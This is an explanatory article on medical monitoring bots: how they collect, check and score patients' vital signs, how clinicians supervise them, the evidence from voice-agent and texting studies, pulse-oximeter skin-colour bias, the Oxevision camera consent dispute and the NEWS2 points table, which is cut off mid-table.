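# Automated patient monitoring by medical bots and the limits of human supervision

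## What a monitoring bot does and what it takes over

A monitoring bot is software that requests or collects a patient's vital signs, interprets them, and decides whether to alert someone or to act. Vital signs are basic body measurements such as pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and blood oxygen; heart-failure clinics add body weight. Some bots just text patients for a blood pressure reading and compare it with a limit. Others use language models and search the patient's record before sorting a reading by urgency. Hospitals use monitoring bots on wards, and clinics use them for remote patient monitoring, in which patients take readings at home and clinicians elsewhere review them. In both settings a clinician usually remains responsible for the bot's work, and how much of it the clinician can check depends on which tasks the bot has taken over.

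### One reading, six steps

When the heart pumps weakly, fluid builds up in the body, which can show as weight gain on a bathroom scale. The patient in this example is an invented 70-year-old woman with heart failure who came home from hospital two weeks ago. The equipment and rules used in her care come from real programmes.

Monitoring starts with asking the patient to weigh herself. *The Effects of Telemonitoring on Patient Compliance With Self-Management Recommendations* reports on an Australian trial of home monitoring in which staff told patients to do this daily, straight after waking and emptying the bladder, without shoes, in light clothing and before taking medication. Patients in the comparison group got a scale and a paper diary and had to remember the instructions on their own. A bot can send a reminder every morning. The tablet system in *Feasibility of a noninvasive heart failure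 telemonitoring system* also displays six yes-or-no questions a day, including questions about breathlessness and swelling.

The woman then steps on the scale, which sends her weight over Bluetooth to a tablet, and the tablet uploads it. *Patient Perspectives on Innovative Telemonitoring Enhanced Care Program for Chronic Heart Failure* describes this arrangement for the monitored patients in the same Australian programme. In the comparison group, nurses visited about every three months to download the weights stored in the scales.

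A patient weighs 74.2 kg, up from 71.0 kg two days ago. The new reading needs checking before anyone interprets it, because her grandson may have been on the scale or she may have been holding a bag. A nurse would ask her to weigh herself again. Software can compare the reading with her earlier weights and request a repeat.

Suppose the repeat gives the same figure. Interpretation means deciding whether that figure is a reason to worry. The programmes in *Benefits of Interventional Telemonitoring on Survival and Unplanned Hospitalization* generated an alert, a message that a reading needs a person's attention, when a patient gained at least 3 kg over two days or 2 kg over five. Certain combinations of worsening symptoms also triggered an alert. Her gain of 3.2 kg meets the weight threshold. Interpretation used to be a nurse's job, and often still is. In 9 of the 12 telemonitoring studies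 in *Posthospitalization Follow-Up of Patients With Heart Failure Using eHealth Solutions*, specialised nurses reviewed the data every day.

Escalation passes the case to a person, or to someone with more authority. The Australian software divided alerts between project nurses and a 24-hour call centre. The home care agency in *Implementation of a Heart Failure Telemonitoring System in Home Care Nursing* did more of this by hand. An administrator saw the alert on a dashboard, a coordinator assigned a nurse, and the administrator forwarded the details to that nurse's phone.

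Clinical staff still respond to the alerts, and the same alert can lead to quite different responses. In one of the two programmes with the 3 kg rule, a nurse phoned the patient and told her to see her general practitioner. In the other, the nurse contacted the cardiology team, which arranged an urgent consultation that usually ended in a change of treatment.

For this patient, the bot handles the request, the transfer of the measurement, the check, the interpretation and part of the escalation, while people still respond. Some systems also automate part of the response by sending the patient self-care advice, and closed-loop devices change treatment without a person approving each change. Even when people handle every response, a nurse who used to look at every weight now sees only the weights that the software passes on.

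### The hours between checks

Hospital wards run the same loop, and nurses have traditionally done nearly all of it. In intensive care, sensors measure the patient continuously. On an ordinary ward, a nurse typically checks the patient every four to eight hours, according to *Impact on Patient Outcomes of Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring on Medical Wards*. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* gives the British minimum as one check every 12 hours. These rounds leave most of the day unmeasured. *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration* covered 38,547 periodic measurements and some 10 million minutes of continuous monitoring over the same 8,890 patient days, which is about four periodic measurements and more than 1,100 monitored minutes per patient per day.

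The gap matters because many patients show warning signs before they collapse. According to *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*, vital signs may start to shift 8 to 24 hours before a cardiac arrest or an emergency transfer to intensive care, and a patient who worsens at night may go unnoticed until morning. Intensive care does not catch everyone in time either. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* cites a European study of surgery in which 73% of the patients who died in hospital had never been in an intensive care unit.

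This schedule causes nurses to miss a great deal. Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring*, cite earlier work in which four-hourly checks missed more than 90% of the episodes when a patient's blood oxygen stayed below 90% for a full hour. Their own trial tested whether giving wards continuous readings helps. Patients on two surgical wards wore wrist monitors, and each ward alternated, in blocks of about four weeks, between receiving the readings and alerts and having all but extreme values hidden. Among the 798 patients in the analysis, the median time with low oxygen over 48 hours was 104 minutes when the readings were hidden and 71 minutes when they were visible.

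That gain is real but limited. Time with low blood pressure or a fast pulse did not fall significantly, and the groups did not differ significantly in transfers to intensive care or in deaths, though there were too few deaths (11 in all) to conclude much. Khanna and colleagues suspect that nurses tired of the alarms. They could not analyse the nurses' bedside responses as planned, because ward staff had documented them too poorly. Continuous measurement improves the early steps of the loop but does little for a patient if nobody answers the alert.

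### How much the bot decides

Two bots can apply the same weight rule and still differ in how much they decide. This is the level of delegation, and a useful scale for it appeared in August 2026 in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper that the US Food and Drug Administration published for discussion only and not as policy. The consultancy summary in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists four levels, which in plain words are these:

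- The bot informs. It shows the nurse a chart with the 3.2 kg gain, or a risk score, and leaves the conclusion to her.
- The bot recommends. It sends the patient a message to go to the emergency department.
- The bot acts under supervision. A closed-loop anaesthesia machine adjusts the drug while an anaesthetist stands by.
- The bot acts alone. An implanted heart device detects a dangerous rhythm and corrects it before anyone could approve the shock.

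The level measures how much authority the software has been given, not how capable it is. As *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* points out, a highly capable system has little delegated authority if a clinician must approve each step before it happens. Risk also depends on the harm that a wrong output could do, which the FDA's scheme rates on a second axis. According to Innolitics, advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to hospital ranks high on risk even though it is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to such advice does not make it less directive.

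Monitoring bots do not fit neatly on this scale because their role depends on how they classify a reading. When a bot raises an alert, it informs or recommends, and a person takes over. But if it classifies a reading as harmless, usually no person reviews it. So even a bot that its makers describe as merely advisory is in effect acting alone on the readings it passes over.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

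In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model triage agent on past home readings and compared its ratings with those of clinicians. The table gives their counts per 100 readings, rounded. An "alert" here means the agent called for attention within 24 hours.

| | Clinicians: needs attention within a day | Clinicians: can wait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 11 | 31 |
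| No alert | 3 | 66 | 69 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the bot flags: 20 of 23, or 87%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 66 of 77, or 86%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true cases, here 20 of 31, or 65%. (The unrounded figures are 88.5%, 85.7% and 63.9%.)

A nurse who receives the alerts notices the positive predictive value most, and it depends heavily on how sick the patients are. Suppose the same bot, with the same sensitivity and specificity, watched a healthier group in which only 5 readings in 100 needed attention. It would catch about four of them and raise about 14 false alerts, so roughly one alert in four would be real.

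Undertriage means rating a case less urgent than the reference judgement does, and overtriage means rating it more urgent. In the table, the 3 missed readings are undertriage and the 11 false alerts are overtriage. The full study used four levels of urgency, so a reading could also be rated one level too high or too low without changing whether it triggered an alert. On the four-level scale, Kim and colleagues found undertriage in 8.1% of readings and overtriage in 22.5%. Overtriage also burdens patients, both the one sent to hospital unnecessarily and the next one in the queue.

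All of these figures depend on the reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome that researchers compare the bot's answers with. Here it was the majority vote of three clinicians. Any two of them chose the same urgency level for only about 60% of readings, and the researchers dropped 33 of 500 readings because all three disagreed. Some of the agent's "errors" may therefore be the panel's. The study also comes from the company that built the agent. Nobody followed up what happened to the patients, so the 87% figure measures agreement with clinicians and doesn't show whether the agent saved lives or prevented hospital admissions.

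### Three ways to supervise

A supervisor is the clinician who is responsible for checking the bot's work and can overrule it. In practice, the word covers three quite different jobs.

One supervisor approves every decision before it takes effect, which is the strictest arrangement and takes the most staff time. To approve the decisions to stay silent as well as the alerts, a nurse would have to look at all 100 readings in the table, just as she would without the bot. Kim and colleagues drew their 500 readings from a single day; at an assumed two minutes each, reviewing them would take one person almost 17 hours. Clinics are therefore likely to settle for approving only the alerts, in which case the approver never sees the 3 missed readings.

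Another supervisor watches while the bot works and can step in, but this amounts to supervision only if they have time to act. RAPS, the regulatory affairs society, considers a device autonomous if it gives people no means to intervene in time, even if someone is watching. If the bot tells our patient to double her diuretic (the drug that drains fluid) and a nurse sees the message an hour later, the patient may already have taken the extra dose. In the slides *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, Agler (2026), an FDA official, lists among the main risks that the machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

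The third kind of supervisor audits a sample of the bot's past decisions. An audit cannot help a patient whose reading the bot has already misjudged, but it can lead to a better rule for later patients. To find missed cases, the auditor has to include readings that raised no alert. An auditor who reads 20 of the 69 such readings will find, on average, slightly less than one of the three missed cases.

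### Why clinics automate, and what worries people about it

Automation is useful because the alternative is often no check at all. *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), from Britain's National Engineering Policy Centre, put the share of unfilled posts in the National Health Service at 7.9% in 2022, up from 5.9% a year earlier. A hospital in Eindhoven is developing a camera that reads vital signs from the patient's face and chest, and the cardiologist Lukas Dekker says in IO+'s *Smart camera eases pressure on nursing staff* (2026) that it saves an average of ten minutes per patient. Automation can also help patients who live hours from the nearest specialist, since they can still use a scale at home. The nurses who applied the 3 kg rule handled alerts only during working hours, five days a week, so a weight that crossed the limit on a Friday evening would have waited until Monday.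 A bot can at least tell the patient that same evening to call for help.

The main worry is that a responsible clinician's name will be on decisions that nobody is effectively checking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, grows as the machine proves reliable. A nurse who has found several hundred alerts in a row to be sensible has little reason to read the next one closely. The National Engineering Policy Centre also warned that clinicians who override the system and turn out to be wrong may be blamed, which pushes them to go along with it. And the less a nurse handles the readings herself, the less she knows about the patient when the bot fails. Rules that only require a human in the loop do not address these problems. According to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should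 grow as systems become more autonomous, or what level of human review is still meaningful.

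## How readings are requested, collected and checked

A monitoring bot gets its readings from a device that measures the patient continuously, from a home device that the patient uses on a schedule, or by asking the patient for a reading by text or telephone. These methods differ in the effort they require from the patient and the errors they are prone to. A wrist sensor takes no effort, but it also measures during activities such as brushing teeth, when movement can distort the reading. A bot on the telephone can tell the patient to sit still, but this requires her to answer the call.

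### Devices that measure continuously

In intensive care, a bedside monitor reads the heart's electrical signal through electrodes on the chest and blood oxygen through a clip on the finger. The wires keep the patient in bed, which matters little in intensive care but is a major drawback on an ordinary ward, where patients recover partly by walking about. Wearables such as the wrist monitors in the trial by Khanna and colleagues send similar signals by radio, but staff then have to deal with flat batteries, dropped connections and patients who take the device off to wash.

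The Eindhoven camera system measures a patient's pulse without attaching anything to the body. It detects the very slight change in the colour of the face with each heartbeat. According to IO+, it uses one camera for the day and two for the night, and software analyses the images around the clock. The developers began in 2021 and have tried the system on "hundreds of patients", but it is unfinished. They must still adapt the model to each group of patients and train it to handle beards, scars and different sleeping positions. The system also has trouble detecting the colour change in darker skin.

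Psychiatric wards in England already use a camera system called Oxevision. Its infrared camera runs all the time and raises alerts about activity in the room, but staff must request vital signs. A nurse selects a patient on a screen, a clear video of the room appears, and the software calculates pulse and breathing rate. According to Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, the video stops after 15 seconds, staff may not view it more than twice in succession, and the picture is blurred when they are responding to an alert. The *Brief guide* (2025) from the CQC, England's care regulator, describes some newer systems that use radar instead of a camera and display only a stick figure or a dot.

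Continuous devices require almost no effort from the patient, which is their main advantage over the other two routes. It also means that nobody needs the patient's agreement to each reading. A patient can avoid being weighed by staying off the scale, but has to persuade someone else to turn off a camera.

### Home devices on a schedule

American guidelines recommend that people with high blood pressure take two readings a minute apart, twice a day, for up to seven days before a clinic visit, which comes to 28 readings over a full week. In *Patients Struggle to Measure Blood Pressure at Home*, the hospital group Mass General Brigham reports asking 3,390 patients for 28 readings a week. It gave them education, personal support and free cuffs that sent in the readings automatically. Even so, 32.7% took no readings, 14.3% took 1 to 11, 18.2% took 12 to 23, and 34.8% took 24 or more.

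Roughly a third of patients did what the programme asked, and a third did nothing. Blood pressure fell in patients who kept measuring and reached the programme's maintenance stage, and the researchers link that fall to a 40% lower risk of death and major heart problems. But that figure covers only the patients who stuck with the programme, and they may also have been more careful about their tablets and diet.

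The schedule takes nearly two hours a week. The American Medical Association's *What doctors wish patients knew about home BP measurement* advises five minutes of quiet sitting before each measurement, with legs uncrossed, feet and back supported, and the arm resting on a firm surface so that the cuff is level with the heart. Each of the fourteen weekly sessions lasts about eight minutes, including two readings and the minute between them.

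Asking for fewer readings would help, but nobody has settled how few are enough. *Optimizing Home Blood Pressure Monitoring Protocols in Older Adults* (Wang, Col and Kwapong, 2026) examined that question using a protocol even more demanding than the guideline, with three readings every morning and evening for eight days, or 48 per person. The Mass General Brigham researchers would prefer wearables that collect blood pressure readings without any effort from the patient.

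Everyday programmes collect far less than this. Rodriguez, Andreadis and colleagues describe a programme at NYU Langone Health in New York that supports about 4,500 patients a month and captured over 100,000 remote blood pressure readings in 2024, or about two per patient per month. Some patients will have sent many more and others none, but at that average rate a bot has few readings from which to detect a change over several days. Rodriguez and colleagues list disengaged patients and awkward devices among the programme's problems, and see an opportunity for language models that talk with patients.

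### Bots that ask by text or telephone

A fixed time of day, a reading that failed to arrive, or a gap in the medical record can trigger a bot's call to a patient. *Closing HEDIS Blood Pressure Management Gaps and Preventing Hypertensive Crises* describes a call triggered by a gap. A 78-year-old woman had had a high blood pressure reading at her last visit, and no one had followed it up. Bhimani recounts the case as chief medical officer of Hippocratic AI, a company that sells voice agents.

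When the bot phones a patient, his wife may answer. Before the bot mentions blood pressure, it should confirm whom it is talking to, usually by asking for a full name and date of birth. This protects the patient's privacy and keeps his wife's reading out of his record. Texting offers a weaker check, because a reply shows which number it came from but not who sent it.

The bot then tells the patient how to prepare for the blood pressure reading. A voice agent can ask about the position of the feet, back and arm one at a time and wait through the five minutes of rest, while a text message can only list the steps. Neither can check whether the cuff is over a thick sleeve, so the bot has to rely on what the patient reports.

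The man then reads out his numbers. "One-fifteen" and "one-fifty" sound much alike, especially on a bad line, but the first is a normal reading and the second is high. A well-designed bot reads the number back as separate digits and waits for him to confirm it. If he texts his readings instead, he may mistype a number, and the same confirmation catches some of those errors.

If a reading is alarming or odd, the bot asks the patient to rest for a few minutes and measure again. It should skip the retry when waiting could be dangerous, for example when a patient with a very high reading also has chest pain. In Bhimani's case the woman's reading was 208/103, and the agent passed her to a triage nurse immediately, although she reported no symptoms of an emergency. This is a single case chosen by the company, so we can't tell from it how often such calls go wrong.

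Patients sometimes don't answer a request for a reading, so the bot needs a time-out, after which it stops waiting and does something else. The right length depends on how fast the patient could get worse. It might be a few hours for someone at home with a serious lung infection, while several days would do no harm for someone with stable high blood pressure.

A patient who doesn't reply may be at work, may be tired of the messages, or may have collapsed. If the bot treats silence as normal, it will miss the patient who has collapsed. Alerting a nurse about every silence would have flagged about a third of the Mass General Brigham patients, and the nurses would soon have stopped calling them. A sensible compromise is to record the reading as missing, never as normal or as a copy of the last one, and then respond according to risk. A stable patient gets another reminder, while one whose last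 reading was worrying gets a call from a person and perhaps a visit.

### A voice agent and 2,000 patients

The best-known test of a bot that telephones for readings was presented at an American Heart Association conference in September 2025. The 2,000 patients, mostly older adults, belonged to Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that the US government funds for older people. Plans get star ratings based partly on how many members with high blood pressure have a recent reading on record that is under the limit. All 2,000 patients lacked such a reading. According to HealthDay (2025), the programme contacted them over ten weeks, using voice agents among other methods. Patients gave a recent reading or took one during the call, and a clinician reviewed the readings before the programme submitted them.

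The headline figures are 85% of patients reached, 67% completing the call, and 60% taking a compliant reading. Of those who took a compliant reading, 68% met the blood pressure target. HealthDay's wording suggests that the 67% and the 60% are both shares of the patients reached. If the 60% were instead a share of completed calls, a third fewer patients would have taken a compliant reading.

| Stage | 60% of patients reached | 60% of completed calls |
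|---|---|---|
| On the list | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reached (85%) | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Completed the call (67% of those reached) | 1,139 | 1,139 |
| Took a compliant reading | 1,020 | 683 |
| Met the target (68% of those readings) | 694 | 465 |

On the more natural interpretation, about half of the patients on the list produced a usable reading and about a third met the target. That is a respectable result for people whose records had a gap, but it is well below the 85% in the headline.

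HealthDay also reports a total of 1,939 closed gaps, which does not fit either column. This is more than the number of patients reached, so it must include gaps closed some other way or in a larger group of patients. HealthDay credits the closed gaps with raising the plan's score by 17 percentage points, from one star to four. If 1,939 gaps account for those 17 points, the measure covered about 11,400 people, far more than the 2,000 on the list, so the calls alone probably did not raise the rating.

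The researchers also estimated that a reading collected by the agent costs 88.7% less than one collected by a nurse's call. If the nurse's reading costs $20, the agent's costs $2.26. How much a clinic saves depends on which costs the estimate leaves out. For example, three minutes of a clinician's time to review the reading, at a dollar a minute, would raise the agent's cost to $5.26, still well under the nurse's.

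The study had no control group of similar patients whom nurses telephoned instead. It is evidence that many older people are willing to talk to a voice agent and take a reading for it, but not that the agent got more readings than nurses would have, that the readings were accurate, or that anyone's blood pressure fell. Satisfaction was above 90% among people who completed the call, but that figure leaves out everyone who hung up. There is also a commercial interest, since one of the researchers, McKay Crowley, works for Guidehealth. A 2026 conference session presented that company's use of voice agents as a success, according to NCQA's *Improving Quality and Stars in the Digital Age*.

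### Two randomized trials of text messages

There is better evidence for texting than for voice agents. Women who had high blood pressure in pregnancy can have a stroke in the days after birth, when getting to a clinic is hardest. In *Comparing standard office-based follow-up with text-based remote monitoring in the management of postpartum hypertension*, Hirshberg, Downes and Srinivas (2018) randomly assigned 206 such women in Philadelphia to either a clinic visit or a home cuff with text reminders. Doctors obtained at least one blood pressure reading within ten days of the birth, the trial's main outcome, for 92% of the women who got texts and 44% of those assigned to a clinic visit. A later analysis of the same trial found that clinic visits had produced readings for about a third of Black women and 70% of other women, and that texting had nearly eliminated the difference.

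This is strong evidence that texting gets readings which would otherwise not exist. The trial was too small to show whether it prevents strokes.

The other trial, *Pulse Oximetry for Monitoring Patients with Covid-19 at Home* (Lee and colleagues, 2022), tested whether adding a measurement to an existing texting programme helped. The programme sent patients automated texts twice a day asking about their breathing and referred those who were getting worse to nurses. The researchers randomly assigned about 2,100 patients to the programme either alone or with a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures blood oxygen. Over the next 30 days, the two groups spent almost the same time alive and out of hospital, averaging 29.5 days without the oximeter and 29.4 with it. Patients' own reports of shortness of breath may already provide most of the information needed to monitor them. The trial did not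 compare texting with no monitoring, so it doesn't show whether the texts themselves helped.

### How a reading can be false

Movement causes most of the problems with continuous devices. A pulse oximeter measures a small, regular change in the light passing through the finger, and tapping on a table can produce a similar change. Camera readings have the same problem when a patient turns over.

Poor cuff technique matters more at home. Dr. Rakotz warns in the American Medical Association's guide that most measurement errors temporarily raise blood pressure. A patient who hurries upstairs, sits on the edge of the bed and lets his arm hang down will probably get a reading that is too high, and a doctor who trusts it may prescribe a drug the patient doesn't need.

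An accurate reading can belong to the wrong person. Couples share bathroom scales, and a camera in a bedroom may pick up a visitor. Missing readings also mislead, and the error is harder to notice. If a patient takes readings only on days when she feels well, her average will look fine however bad the other days are.

Some false readings are deliberate. A patient who is tired of reminders can type 120/80 every morning, and a patient on a psychiatric ward can cover a sensor. In a 2021 safety assessment of Oxevision, a London mental health trust listed sensor tampering and the display of wrong data among the risks and judged both acceptable, according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026).

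Skin colour causes the best-documented error. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through the finger and estimates, from how much gets through, what share of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood drawn from an artery at nearly the same moment. When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96% at one Michigan hospital, the arterial blood was actually below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a larger group from many intensive care units, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

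These errors affect treatment. During the pandemic, doctors used oxygen levels to decide who should get certain Covid-19 drugs. *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment Eligibility Among Patients With COVID-19* (Fawzy et al., 2022) estimated that falsely high readings had delayed or hidden patients' eligibility, and that this happened more often to Black patients. A bot that always calls a nurse when the oxygen reading falls below 92% will call later for some dark-skinned patients than for equally ill light-skinned patients.

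In January 2025 the FDA proposed stricter testing of oximeters in draft guidance. In 2013 it had asked makers to test an oximeter on at least ten healthy people, at least two of them with dark skin. The draft raises the minimum to 150 people across a range of skin tones. It covers oximeters sold for medical use, but not the cheaper "wellness" devices in many homes. Draft guidance is not binding. In the meantime, the FDA has advised doctors to rely, where they can, more on how a patient's oxygen level changes over time than on a single cut-off.

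### What the checks catch

The simplest check on a reading is a plausibility limit. Software can reject an oxygen level of 104%, or a weight of 742 kg where the patient meant 74.2. The limits have to be wide because very sick people do have extreme readings. A bot that rejected every systolic pressure (the first of the two blood pressure numbers) above 200 would have discarded the only important figure from the call in Bhimani's case, a reading of 208.

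Many devices also compute a signal-quality score, which rates how closely the raw signal resembles a clean pulse. A poor score usually means movement or a loose sensor, but it can also mean that little blood is reaching the fingers, as happens when a patient is cold or going into shock. Software that discards low-quality stretches may therefore stop producing readings when the patient most needs monitoring, so a long run of bad signal should lead someone to check on the patient.

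Cross-checks compare a reading with another source. If the chest electrodes give a pulse of 60 and the finger clip gives 120, at least one is wrong. Comparing the heart-failure patient's weight with her own past weights would show if her grandson had stepped on the scale, but might miss a husband of about her weight. The comparison only helps if the two sources can go wrong separately, since two cuffs on the same badly placed arm will give similar wrong readings.

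That leaves asking for a repeat, which is cheap and very effective against bad luck. It does nothing about an error that comes back every time. Each reading can be written as

reading = true value + *b* + *e*

where *b* is the systematic error, the same every time, and *e* is random error, which is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Averaging *n* readings shrinks the typical size of the random part from *s* to *s*/√*n*, provided the random errors are independent. It leaves *b* exactly as it was.

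Suppose a man's true systolic pressure is 132, letting his arm hang adds 10 to each reading, and random error is typically about 8. One reading will usually fall between 134 and 150. If he takes all 28 readings the guideline suggests, the average will be 142, give or take 1.5, which wrongly puts him above 140. Supporting his arm with a pillow would have improved the estimate more than taking the other 27 readings.

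Watching for change can help with pulse oximeters because *b* in the same equation, if it stays constant, cancels when one reading is subtracted from another. This helps only partly, since the error from skin colour may grow as oxygen falls.

Repeat readings can also add error if the bot asks for them only after an unfavourable result. Suppose a patient's true systolic pressure is 142, with the same random error of 8 and no bias. A single reading falls below 140 about 40% of the time. If the bot accepts any reading below 140 but asks for one more after a higher one, the chance of a passing figure rises to 64%, and with two retries to 79%, though the patient's blood pressure hasn't changed. A programme that earns stars for readings under the limit has a reason to write this rule, and may do so without noticing its effect. The remedy is to decide in advance how many readings to take and to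 average all of them.

In a November 2025 recall, Abbott, an American device maker, warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, which people with diabetes wear on the arm, were giving falsely low glucose readings over long periods. The recall covered about 3 million sensors in the United States. Glucose isn't a vital sign, but any continuous sensor could fail this way. A person who sees a low reading eats sugar or skips insulin, and either can be dangerous if the true level is normal or high. Abbott had received reports of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected. Checking the sensor again would have given another low reading, but a finger-prick test could expose the fault because it measures glucose in a different way.

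### Oxevision and consent to cameras

All these checks concern whether a reading is accurate, but a camera in a patient's bedroom also raises the question of whether it should be taken at all. Half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric services, have used the camera system Oxevision, according to LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients to be examined*. The system is now before the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex.

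Nurses on these wards check patients through the night, and may wake them by getting close enough to see them breathing. When Oxford Health began a pilot in 2017, it hoped that the camera would let patients sleep and give them more privacy. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient care* (2025) reports that, six months into a pilot on two wards, staff gave positive feedback on physical health monitoring and patients' sleep.

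The maker, Oxehealth, now called LIO Health, says it built the system because mental health providers asked for help providing safer care. Its head of patient safety, Laura Couzens, told Channel 4 News in *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny* that the company never designed it to replace nurses, fully supports explicit consent and does not tell hospitals how to use it. She has also cited 1,774 incidents in which, she said, the system helped staff respond to patients who could otherwise have come to serious harm. That count comes from the company, and nobody knows how many of those patients a nurse would have reached anyway.

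A nurse sees 15 seconds at a time, but the camera records continuously, and critics object to that as well. Stop Oxevision's *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* calls the practice blanket, 24-hour surveillance without ongoing informed consent. Oppenheim's *NHS trusts 'must stop' filming mental health patients in bedrooms 24/7* had reported years earlier that the system kept its recordings for 24 to 72 hours. According to the user-led network NSUN, the company conceded at the inquiry only in October 2025 that the camera recorded around the clock, and many patients never learn of it. Patients who have heard only about the short clips have not really agreed to the continuous recording.

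The Lampard Inquiry's summary shows that trusts have handled consent very differently. Oxford Health, which now has the system in 25 of its 26 mental health wards, says it has always kept the camera off until the patient agrees. Clinicians there can override a refusal if the patient lacks the capacity to decide and they think the camera is in the patient's interest. East London uses the cameras only in seclusion, where staff isolate a patient in a room, and does not always ask for consent. It argues that patients in seclusion are often too unwell for a meaningful conversation, and that asking could cause distress and delay monitoring. South London and Maudsley, which no longer uses the system, did not ask for consent and reported no problems.

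The North East London trust at first informed patients about the system but did not require their consent. By October 2023, its rules kept the camera off in bedrooms unless the patient opted in. A review in July 2025 found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims or that patients' consent was informed and free from pressure. It recommended removing the system from all bedrooms and phasing it out elsewhere. A later paper looked at other ways to monitor vital signs and recommended keeping the cameras in seclusion rooms and in the suites that hold people detained under emergency powers. The trust has since taken the system out of most wards but kept the cameras on by default in those rooms and suites.

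Staff have the strongest case for a camera when a patient is too disturbed to approach safely, which is also when the patient is least able to refuse. Some of these patients are also the most likely to suffer from it. Sophie Alderman, who died in an Essex hospital in 2022, feared being spied on. Her mother told the inquiry that the camera had worsened her daughter's paranoia, according to LBC. An NHS worker whom Channel 4 News calls Loretta says that staff used Oxevision on her after she had refused it, and that she dragged her mattress into the shower to get away from it. In April 2026, the health ombudsman partly upheld a complaint from another patient in Essex. Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* reports that the trust had failed to seek her consent, inform her properly, or turn the camera off when she asked.

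Another concern is that staff look at the screen when they should be looking at the patient. Channel 4 News reports that Elise Sebastian, aged 16, died on an Essex ward where staff had muted the Oxevision monitor and had not checked on her adequately. The camera did not cause those failures, but critics argue that wards come to rely on it and that muting the monitor removes whatever safety it adds. In *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), the charity Rethink Mental Illness warned that short-staffed providers might use such technology to "short-circuit" personal care.

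There is little evidence that the cameras improve safety. A review commissioned by NHS England found that "the current evidence base does not support the use of surveillance technologies" to improve safety or care, or to cut costs, on psychiatric wards. This does not prove that the cameras fail, but it leaves trusts with little to justify the intrusion. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* therefore tells trusts to seek consent from every patient able to give it and never to impose blanket use of such technology on a whole ward. If a patient cannot decide, someone with legal authority must decide for them, or staff must follow a formal process to determine the patient's best interests. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Transcript of Hearing 13 October 2025* (2025), the Essex trust changed its position on consent in April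 2025, apparently in response to the principles. NSUN (2025) calls the principles a weak appeal that does not oblige trusts to do anything.

Better design could settle part of the argument. In Eindhoven, patients can pull a cord to cover the cameras while they wash or have visitors. They do not need permission, and the system keeps running, so nobody has to restart it. Psychiatric wards could not always allow this, because some patients would leave the cameras covered when they were most at risk. But it would give many others a much more effective right to refuse than a form signed on admission does. As of October 2026, the inquiry's chair, Baroness Lampard, is considering whether to make interim recommendations on Oxevision.

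## Scoring readings with fixed rules and statistical models

Once a reading has passed its checks, the bot decides whether it is a reason to worry. The simplest bots compare the reading with a fixed limit. Others add up points for several vital signs, compare the reading with the patient's past readings, or run a statistical model trained on old hospital records. The more elaborate methods use more information about the patient but make it harder for a nurse to see why an alert appeared.

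### One limit on one reading

The rule that alerts when a heart-failure patient gains 3 kg in two days uses a single threshold. It needs only one cheap device, gives the same result every time for the same readings, and is simple enough for a nurse to check in her head. But a gain of 2.9 kg triggers no alert, and the rule doesn't account for anything else about the patient, such as a new drug that causes water retention. Developers of language-model agents hope their systems will account for such information.

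Setting a separate limit for each vital sign catches more kinds of problems but also produces more false alerts. Suppose a patient who is doing well has a 5% chance each day of crossing any given limit by chance. With five limits and independent errors, the probability of at least one false alert is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23% a day. Wider limits would reduce false alerts, but they would miss patients whose readings are all moderately abnormal but not extreme.

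### Adding up points

An early warning score turns each vital sign into points, and the total shows how urgently the patient needs review. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) introduced NEWS2, the standard score in Britain's National Health Service. The college had launched the first version, NEWS, in 2012 because hospitals were using many different scores, and staff who moved between hospitals could misunderstand each other. Bryan Williams, who chaired the work, writes that designing the score was fairly easy compared with persuading supporters of existing scores to give them up.

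The points in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017) rise as a reading moves away from the normal range in either direction:

| Points | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | ≤8 | | 9–11 | 12–20 | | 21–24 | ≥25 |
| Blood oxygen (%), scale 1 | ≤91 | 92–93 | 94–95 | ≥96 | | | |
| Blood oxygen (%), scale 2 | ≤83 | 84–85 | 86–87 | 88–92, or ≥93 on air | 93–94 on oxygen | 95–96 on oxygen | ≥97 on oxygen |
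| Air or extra oxygen | | oxygen | | air | | | |
| Systolic pressure | ≤90 | 91–100 | 101–110 | 111–219 | | | ≥220 |
| Pulse | ≤40 | | 41–50 | 51–90 | 91–110 | 111–130 | ≥131 |
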